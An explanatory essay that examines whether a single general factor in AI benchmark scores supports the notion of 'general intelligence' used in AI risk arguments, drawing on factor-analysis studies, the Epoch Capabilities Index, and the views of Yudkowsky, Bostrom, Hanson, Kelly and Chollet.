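# Does a single benchmark factor vindicate "general intelligence" in AI risk arguments?

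## How one factor is found in AI benchmark scores

People who argue that AI could become dangerous often refer to "general intelligence", a single capacity for solving problems that engineers might raise past the human level and keep raising. Critics of those arguments deny that such a single capacity exists. Both sides can now argue over data from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much so that a single number per model accounts for most of the differences between their scores.

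In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor behind performance on all of them, which he called g. Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Researchers now apply the statistical methods that grew out of Spearman's work to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

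### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so the analyst first rescales each column so that its scores average zero and their variance, the usual measure of spread, is one. A table of twelve benchmarks then has a total variance of twelve.

The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if scores on the two benchmarks rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and negative if models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. A variant called rank correlation uses only the order of the models, which helps when scores bunch up near 0% or 100%. Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, and if all 66 correlations are positive, the table shows a positive manifold. This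 isn't guaranteed, since a few correlations might well be negative if developers could improve coding only by giving up some recall of facts.

The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. When all the columns rise together, the weights are roughly equal and the component is close to a plain average. The component's variance is called its eigenvalue. In a table of twelve columns, an eigenvalue of 9.5 means that the component accounts for as much variance as nine and a half columns, and dividing it by twelve gives the component's share of the total. The second component is found the same way from the variation the first leaves unexplained, and so on until none remains.

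Any table has a first component, even a table of pure noise, because chance alone makes some columns correlate. To decide how many components to keep, analysts usually use parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. They generate many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and keep a real component only if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the corresponding component in 95% of the random tables.

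Factor analysis is a close relative with different bookkeeping. A principal component absorbs all kinds of variation, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as noise in its grading. In factor analysis each score splits into a part that comes from common factors and a remainder unique to that benchmark:

score = loading × factor + remainder

A benchmark's loading is how strongly it follows the factor. Papers quote percentages from both methods, but these are not interchangeable, because only the variation that benchmarks share counts towards the factors.

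### What the share of variance measures

Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at the same positive value, r. The first principal component is then an equally weighted sum of the k columns. The variance of a plain sum is the total of every variance and covariance in the table, which is k ones plus k(k − 1) copies of r. Scaling the weights to the standard length divides that by k and leaves an eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r. Its share of the k units of variance is

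share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair among three tests correlates at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 1.6)/3, or 87%, of the variance in scores. With twelve tests, the share is 81% if they correlate at 0.79 and 8% if they are uncorrelated. As the number of tests grows, the share approaches the correlation between tests.

So "one factor explains 80% of the variance" is another way of stating the average correlation between the tests. It does not show why they correlate, since one ability used in every test would produce the same figure as a dozen separate abilities that happen to improve together. The figure also depends heavily on which models are included. Almost any two benchmarks will rank models in a similar order if the models date from 2019 to 2026, but the rankings can differ far more if all the models were released in the same season.

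### Early studies

The first large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), started with scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and results. Many entries were near-copies of each other, so Ilić and Gignac cut the list to 591. Scores on the twelve tests, which covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge, were all positively correlated with each other. The mean correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical human samples.

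Their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The formula above would give 75%. Much of the gap comes from the differences in counting variance just described, because they used factor analysis and also fitted a smaller second factor for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

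The result is somewhat weakened by the choice of tests. The battery had no spatial tests, and its three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which is close to counting one test three times. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to pose novel problems, but a model trained on a vast body of text may be drawing on expertise it has already acquired.

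An earlier, smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and text prediction rather than a single factor. It covered only 29 models, and with so few the fit was poor. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on text prediction. That pattern is hard to explain with a single factor.

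The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that Maimon and colleagues extracted eight factors from 60 models using a more permissive rule than parallel analysis.

### Current models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median rank correlation is 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (the methods note counts 15). Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding skills were largely separate, the second median should be much lower than the first.

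Some of this agreement arises because the models were released years apart, as Epoch AI itself warns. Its scores for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common.

Zhu's study deals with the calendar directly. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks first, then took a snapshot of the leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. The snapshot covers 421 model configurations, each one model at one setting of reasoning effort, and twelve benchmarks, ranging from graduate science questions to banking workflows and paid professional tasks. Only 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark, and the main results are based on those.

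All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula gives. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 95th percentile of 1.79 for random tables of the same size. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the corresponding random value of 1.57. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, these results indicated one factor.

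The rule is crude here, though. The first component accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven, and the second component would need nearly two thirds of that remainder to pass. It accounts for more than a third, but would account for less than a tenth if every pair of benchmarks correlated equally. The table therefore has some further structure, though too little to count as a factor by this test.

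To remove the effect of release date, Zhu estimated how each benchmark's scores rise over time, subtracted that trend and reran the factor analysis on what remained. Zhu extracted three factors for this comparison, because a single factor would account for 100% of the shared variance by definition. The first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with either no change or a large drop. With only one row per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points.

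The general factor's share of the variance fell after the adjustment for date but did not collapse, and parallel analysis still gave one factor, which suggests that the factor is more than a shared trend over time. Because newer models are better, subtracting the date also subtracts some real progress. The adjustment removes only a straight-line trend, so any curve in the trend stays in the data.

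Zhu then tried prediction. The procedure hides one benchmark and estimates its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factors. On the four benchmarks of economically valuable work, the average alone reached an R² of 0.77, meaning that it accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors reached 0.81. (Release date and model size, with no benchmark scores at all, managed 0.46.)

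The gain from extra factors is small, but its interval excludes zero, and Zhu found a similar average gain on the other eight benchmarks. The gain appears only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better than the extra factors did, though those methods were less accurate overall. The further dimensions probably exist, and on these data they add about four points to the seventy-seven achieved with a single number.

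### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Full tables like Zhu's, which has 96 rows, are rare because new benchmarks replace old ones within a year or two, and nobody runs every old model on every new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill less than a fifth of the cells in the table. Its method for combining such incomplete data is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for merging many benchmarks into one number per model.

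Each model gets one unknown, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score is then

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it 12%. A steep slope means that a benchmark goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a short stretch of capability.

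A computer adjusts all the unknowns together until the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test still end up on one scale, because other models shared tests with each of them.

Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change how well the equation fits, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't establish whether each point represents an equal amount of anything. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score, and every score can change slightly when new results are added.

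The ECI cannot prove that capability has one dimension, because its equation assumes this. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures a model's capabilities, but they adopt the assumption because it is simple.

How well the simple version fits can count as evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between expected and actual results was 0.81. Some of the misses vary by company. Claude models beat their expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fell short on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

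The general score can also be a poor guide for choosing between contemporary frontier models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On separate indices for each field, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Over longer periods, changes in the general score outweigh such differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 155, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. It ranked second of the 151 models tracked at its release in December 2025 and now ranks 44th of 242, and the best score is now 173. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to build models that reason at length before they answer.

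Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are now the top two models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

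## What Yudkowsky and Bostrom mean by general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known arguments that AI could become far more intelligent than humans, perhaps very quickly. They did most of this work before anyone had a large table of AI benchmark scores to analyse, and neither defined intelligence by correlations between tests.

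### Yudkowsky's definition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could steer a chess game towards a win but could do nothing else. Humans work across domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The word "efficient" distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which also produces many kinds of working designs but needs far more time and computation.

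In an earlier blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimization power in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a system achieved, the system exerted 10 bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. But the result depends on which outcomes someone chooses to count as possible. By 2013, he accepted that this kind of measure corresponds poorly to most of what people can observe in history.

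In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction means working out what you will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A more general system can do both in a wider range of situations.

Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans build reactors and rockets, which they did not evolve to do. He also argues that natural selection does not seem to have run into steeply diminishing returns, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". In *New report*, a post announcing the paper,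 he suggests that hominid brains grew because extra brain tissue became more useful over time, presumably as its wiring improved.

In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that a village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side on a scale of intelligence with room for mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to put them at opposite ends. He argued that an AI might therefore seem merely stupid for many years, then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in a month or so.

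### Generality and g

Spearman's g describes variation within a population, whereas generality in Yudkowsky's sense is the breadth of problems that a single system can handle.

The ability to learn many different fields and a general factor (g) in test scores can each exist without the other. If all humans were clones with identical test scores, there would be no variation and so no g, but each clone could still learn chemistry, law and carpentry. A hundred chess programs of different strengths, tested on openings, endgames and tactical puzzles, would probably show a strong general factor, although none could do anything except play chess.

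g concerns differences like the one between the village idiot and Einstein, which is tiny on Yudkowsky's scale. His argument depends on the much larger gap between chimpanzees and humans. So a general factor across AI models does not show that any of those models is general in his sense. The range of the tests is better evidence. A model that does well on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks can handle many kinds of problem, whether or not the scores correlate across models.

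### Bostrom's superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He describes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- **Speed:** a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
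- **Collective:** a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many domains. Bostrom's example is a planet with our technology and a million times our population.
- **Quality:** a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that engineers simply increase. Bostrom notes that some people cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal, and concludes that human talents depend on specialised circuits as well as on general intelligence. An AI with specialised circuits for engineering or business strategy would have a big advantage over humans, who must rely on general-purpose thinking in those fields.

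Bostrom also doubts that the three forms of superintelligence can be definitively ranked. Speed helps most with long chains of steps, while having many minds helps most with work that divides into parts. He does treat the forms as equivalent in that a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

### The growth equation

When Bostrom turns to how fast a machine might improve, he does treat intelligence as a quantity:

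rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little gain. At first, human developers supply most of the effort. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than everyone else, and from then on each gain in its intelligence adds noticeably to the effort behind the next.

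In the simplest case, recalcitrance stays at a constant value R, the system does all the work, and its optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Then

dI/dt = I / R

The more intelligent the system is, the faster its intelligence grows. The solution is

I(t) = I₀ × e^(t/R)

where I₀ is the intelligence it starts with. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × R. If R is one year, intelligence doubles roughly every eight months and grows about 22,000-fold in ten years. If optimization power is only proportional to intelligence, rather than equal to it, growth is still exponential with a different doubling time.

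Bostrom also works through a steeper case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) and people outside the system keep contributing a constant effort, c:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

If outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the first doubling after the crossover, where I equals c, takes only 7.5 months. Under the formula, intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, but a real system would run into physical limits first.

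Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low near the human level, because an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb a library within weeks, and its owners could buy more computers to run it on. But he calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance.

### Which claims need a quantity

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a general factor. To apply it, you compare the system with humans separately in each domain, such as mathematics, persuasion, and engineering, so the definition would work even if these abilities were completely uncorrelated. A general factor matters only for how likely it is that one system will surpass humans in nearly every domain at about the same time.

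The original argument for an intelligence explosion also began with comparisons. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. But a long run of improvements might not amount to much if each were smaller than the last. To rule that out, you need a quantity that measures how large the improvements are.

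David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), restates the argument so that the quantity need not be intelligence as a whole. He starts from a self-amplifying capacity, G, such as skill at designing AI. Systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. He then assumes that humans can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and that G is correlated with some other capacity we care about, H, such as skill at scientific research, so that a large enough increase in G always brings some further increase in H. If these assumptions hold and nothing interferes, G explodes and H rises with it.

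Benchmark data are more directly relevant to this version because it depends on a correlation between capacities. But the correlations hold among existing models, and Chalmers's argument requires H to keep rising with G well beyond them. By writing "in proportion", he also still assumes a scale for G.

### What happens when the scale changes

Suppose that intelligence grows exponentially, as in Bostrom's simplest case, and someone decides to report its logarithm instead, L = ln I. Then

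L(t) = ln I₀ + t/R

This is a straight line. The system is the same and improves in the same way, but the explosion has become steady progress.

Nobody can count units of intelligence the way biologists count bacteria, so nothing makes I the true scale and L the distorted one. Recalcitrance that is constant on the I scale rises exponentially on the L scale, because exponentially growing effort produces only a constant rate of gain in L.

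The choice of scale can even decide whether progress seems to stop. If the first version of an AI system makes an error on half its steps, and each new version halves the error rate, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%, then levels off below 100%. For the same versions, the average number of steps per error goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and keeps doubling.

Rescaling scores doesn't change the order in which systems overtake one another, or the dates when they do, as long as higher scores stay higher. If an AI surpasses the best human physicist in March and all human physicists combined in May, it does so on every such scale. Bostrom's distinction between a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, and a slow one, which lasts decades or centuries, is also mostly unaffected, because these are intervals between landmarks. But you can't predict when the landmarks will arrive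 just by extending a curve, because a trend that is straight on one scale can bend on another.

### Whether current measures have real units

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale for temperature, but exam marks are not one for mathematical ability, since a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better than a pupil who gets 4.

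The ECI has the same weakness, because its intervals depend on its S-shaped curve and other curves fit about as well. Lewis points to a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the S-shaped curve had an R² of 0.864 and a straight line clipped at both ends had 0.868. Swapping the curve would change some of the gaps between models but not the overall pattern.

Lewis is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. The best ECI score began to rise faster in 2024, when researchers were also releasing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests suit the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. Benchmarks released since the acceleration began have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests, although Lewis calls this analysis "far from conclusive".

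Another popular measure is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR estimates for each model. It is the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. Lewis argues that the graphs of time horizons and ECI scores are essentially the same with a different vertical axis, because the logarithm of the time horizon tracks the ECI fairly well. The graphs look very different because time horizons have grown exponentially, while ECI scores have risen more nearly linearly.

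Time horizon is measured in a real unit, minutes, but capability may not be proportional to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which seems like a good reason not to interpret time horizon that way.

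Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a more capable model. People can also rank some gaps by size without a unit of measurement. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Yudkowsky uses the village idiot and Einstein to claim only that one gap is much smaller than another, which could be true even if intelligence has no natural unit.

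### Measuring effects instead

Yudkowsky could reply that we should measure what intelligence does. He recommends reasoning about growth in observable quantities. He compares a premature definition of intelligence to defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things gave off. He also thinks that if a machine could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, it would hardly matter whether we called the machine intelligent.

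Yudkowsky's central question is about returns, specifically whether an improvement in an AI's ability leads to a further improvement of at least the same size. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each fission led on average to slightly more than one further fission (the multiplication factor was 1.0006), and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. With a factor below 1, the reaction would have died out. Physicists could count neutrons, but comparing the sizes of two improvements in ability again raises the problem of what units to use.

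Measuring research speed avoids much of that problem. If a team using AI takes six months to get a result that would otherwise have taken a year, AI has doubled the team's speed. This is a true ratio because time has a real zero. Researchers can then check whether the faster work produces AI that speeds up research even more. They still have to choose which results to time, and AI might speed up some kinds of research far more than others.

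Lewis also considers economic effects the least bad summary of AI progress, since it's much more obvious why anyone should care if unemployment doubles than if the ECI reaches 300. But economic effects are only loosely linked to capability. As time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies found effects on software developers' productivity ranging from −20% to +20%. People need time to change how they work, and better tools may at first make a job more pleasant rather than faster.

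In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding uses the focus on effects to argue against the explosion hypothesis. If improving machines takes the whole economy, then whether intelligence can explode is basically a question of whether the economy can. Vinding grants that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but sees recent trends in economic and hardware growth as some reason for scepticism.

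### Hanson's "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the concept itself. In his 2011 blog post *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at theories of betterness, and soon rules the world. The story sounds silly because "better" is only a summary word for many separate qualities. Hanson thinks "intelligent" is much the same. An intelligent person, company or machine has many useful capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all.

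Applied to benchmarks, this is the summary reading, in which a general factor only averages many separate abilities that happen to rise together. In the alternative, the common-cause reading, one underlying ability drives them all.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two writers' earlier exchanges on the subject. Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build better tools, roughly as a self-improving AI would, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

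Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The tools helped the team work but did not improve the brains that designed the next tools. An AI that can redesign itself would not have that limitation.

He can also answer with the comparison to chimpanzees. Evolution changed the human brain, and chemistry, law and navigation all became possible, most of them long afterwards, without evolution improving our ability at each one separately. This suggests that many abilities can share a mechanism, which nobody would say of all the things we call better. Hanson could reply that the brain has many parts, which evolution refined over a very long time, and that people worked out chemistry and law through small insights accumulated over centuries.

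Hanson also accepts that many abilities can improve together when something has been holding them all back. For example, a heavily drugged person gets better at almost every mental task as the drug wears off. More computing power might similarly improve many of an AI's abilities, since a system that thinks faster can do more in the same amount of time. But as long as other developers can buy the same hardware, this doesn't give one project the runaway lead that Hanson doubts.

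## The objections of Kelly, Chollet and Drexler

Hanson objects that "intelligent" is only a summary word for many separate qualities. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, denies that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, denies that intelligence is general or that it resides in one brain. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to surpass us at practically every task, but doubts that this requires a single agent with its own goals.

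### Kelly: no single line

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly says people usually picture intelligence as a scale like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end, and AI getting steadily louder. He thinks this repeats the old mistake of imagining evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today, including bacteria, has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it.

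Kelly asks how to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and finds no scientific evidence of a correct order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at most other kinds of thinking. Kelly argues that each mind is a bundle of abilities like these, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

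Kelly also argues from engineering. He expects a general-purpose mind to lose to specialised ones, just as a Swiss Army knife does many jobs passably but none as well as a dedicated tool. Machines collectively already beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything, and he predicts that the same will hold for thinking. He admits that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

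The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He leaves open whether intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that "smarter than humans" would still be meaningful if it did. He gives the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten, because they are all better than him at each of those skills.

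Suppose one system rates 9 and 6 on two skills, and another rates 4 and 3. The first system is ahead however much weight we give to each skill. If it rates 9 and 2 instead, it is ahead only if the first skill gets more than a sixth of the weight. Kelly's squirrel is an example of the second case, where the ranking depends on the weights. Bostrom's superintelligence, which exceeds us in virtually all domains, is close to the first case.

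Felten expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another. A reader objected in the comments that we know the component skills of playing centre field in baseball, but may not know those of intelligence as well. That makes it hard to be sure a machine has surpassed us in every dimension, though this uncertainty would matter less if the machine were ahead on everything anyone thought to test.

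Correlations across models with very different budgets can't rule out the trade-offs Kelly describes. Models that are better at coding also tend to be better at nearly everything else (the positive manifold), but this could be because they have more computing power behind them. A developer with a fixed budget could still have to give up some coding ability to get better recall of facts, just as a household with a fixed income has to choose between food and housing even though rich households spend more than poor ones on both.

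### Do the weights matter?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a more careful version of Kelly's objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. In their view, a system's general intelligence depends on how many kinds of goals it can achieve by using information, and in how many kinds of environment. Turning this into one number requires dividing the possible tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts. A system might score 3.56 on one index and very differently on another that is about equally plausible.

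They doubt, for example, that vision belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than us at others, sometimes within the same field. So a system that makes a bizarre mistake may still have general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't prove that it has broad abilities.

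Part of their argument depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. Among current AI models, they are strong, at least for the abilities that benchmarks test.

Suppose that there are twelve benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.8, close to the mean of 0.79 that Zhu found. One analyst adds up the first six and another adds up the other six, so their indices have no benchmark in common. If each benchmark has a variance of one, each index has a variance of 6 + (30 × 0.8) = 30. The covariance between the indices is 36 × 0.8 = 28.8, because each of the six benchmarks in one index pairs with each of the six in the other. Then

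correlation between indices = 28.8 / 30 = 0.96

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, these two indices will put a random pair of models in the same order about 91% of the time. Even a single benchmark would correlate at 0.88 with the average of six others. But if the benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.1, the two six-benchmark indices would correlate at 0.4, and the ranking of models would depend heavily on whose index you used.

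The choice of weights hardly matters among current models, except when two are nearly tied, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are.

The calculation doesn't extend to minds outside the sample. The models in Zhu's table were built with broadly similar methods and training data, which might be why their abilities rise together. A chess program would score roughly zero on all twelve benchmarks while playing far better chess than any human, so its rank would depend entirely on how much weight chess gets. A squirrel's rank would also depend on how its abilities are weighted, and possibly so would the rank of some future AI that works very differently. The calculation also doesn't cover abilities that the benchmarks leave out, such as grasping objects.

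### Chollet: intelligence in a body and a culture

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He argues that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because the brain has built-in expectations of grasping hands and eyes on a moving head.

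Chollet also thinks that a brain is one part of a larger system, which includes the body, other people and culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. Ten thousand years ago, even the most gifted person probably spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks most human intelligence is now outside our brains, in books, computers and institutions. He therefore expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, and doubts that this AI could build a better one by itself, any more than a single person could.

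Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem averages over all possible problems, including those from worlds where the past doesn't help predict the future. Our world is highly patterned, so a method that learns from experience can do well across a huge range of real problems.

His example is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, then after M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

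probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it is 5/6. After 100 flips, it is about 73% if 73 were heads, and about 8% if seven were.

Another rule might always put the probability of heads at 0.73. If that is the coin's true bias, this fixed rule is right from the start, and Laplace's rule gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed rule stays badly wrong, while the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches 7%. Laplace's rule is more general in this sense, and humans are more general still. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, but a person notices the pattern and predicts every flip.

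None of these methods can beat 50% on a fair coin. No method has an advantage if every possible sequence of flips is equally likely. But someone who assumed this would still expect tails half the time after a thousand heads in a row, and nobody acts as if that assumption were true.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the octopus. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, and unable to adapt to eight arms. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule's estimate of the chance of heads also starts at 73%, but falls to about 13% after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Yudkowsky doesn't think much depends on which is right, since people can learn to drive cars, fly planes and walk on the Moon, none of which they evolved to do.

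This seems a good answer to the theorem. One method can be far more general than another without being universal. But it doesn't show that every pair of minds can be ranked, because one mind might be better at one large class of real problems and worse at another.

Yudkowsky also doubts that Chollet's examples from culture show a limit on AI. Children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could develop without them. And in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself.

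Go is an easy case, since a computer knows the rules and can play millions of games very quickly. Kelly points out that biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Yudkowsky accepts that learning takes some experience, but says it doesn't follow that it takes a lot, or that it takes decades rather than days. The disagreement is partly about how much experience an AI would need to do new science, which we can't learn from Go.

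Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would solve seemingly unsolvable problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that humans all have nearly the same brain design. If an ability required ten genetic parts and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution would then hardly favour any of the parts, so complex abilities must be nearly universal in a species. The differences between people, which g measures, therefore put no clear limit on what a different design could do.

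### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The fewer examples and the less built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent it is. If two systems both score 90% on a test, one after ten practice problems and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent.

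On this definition, high benchmark scores may reflect spending on training rather than intelligence. A developer who pays for enough training data and practice can raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once without making it any better at learning something new. This would produce a strong general factor caused mainly by spending. This possibility sharpens Ilić and Gignac's question of whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Correlations between scores can't answer that question, because they don't show how each model acquired its skills.

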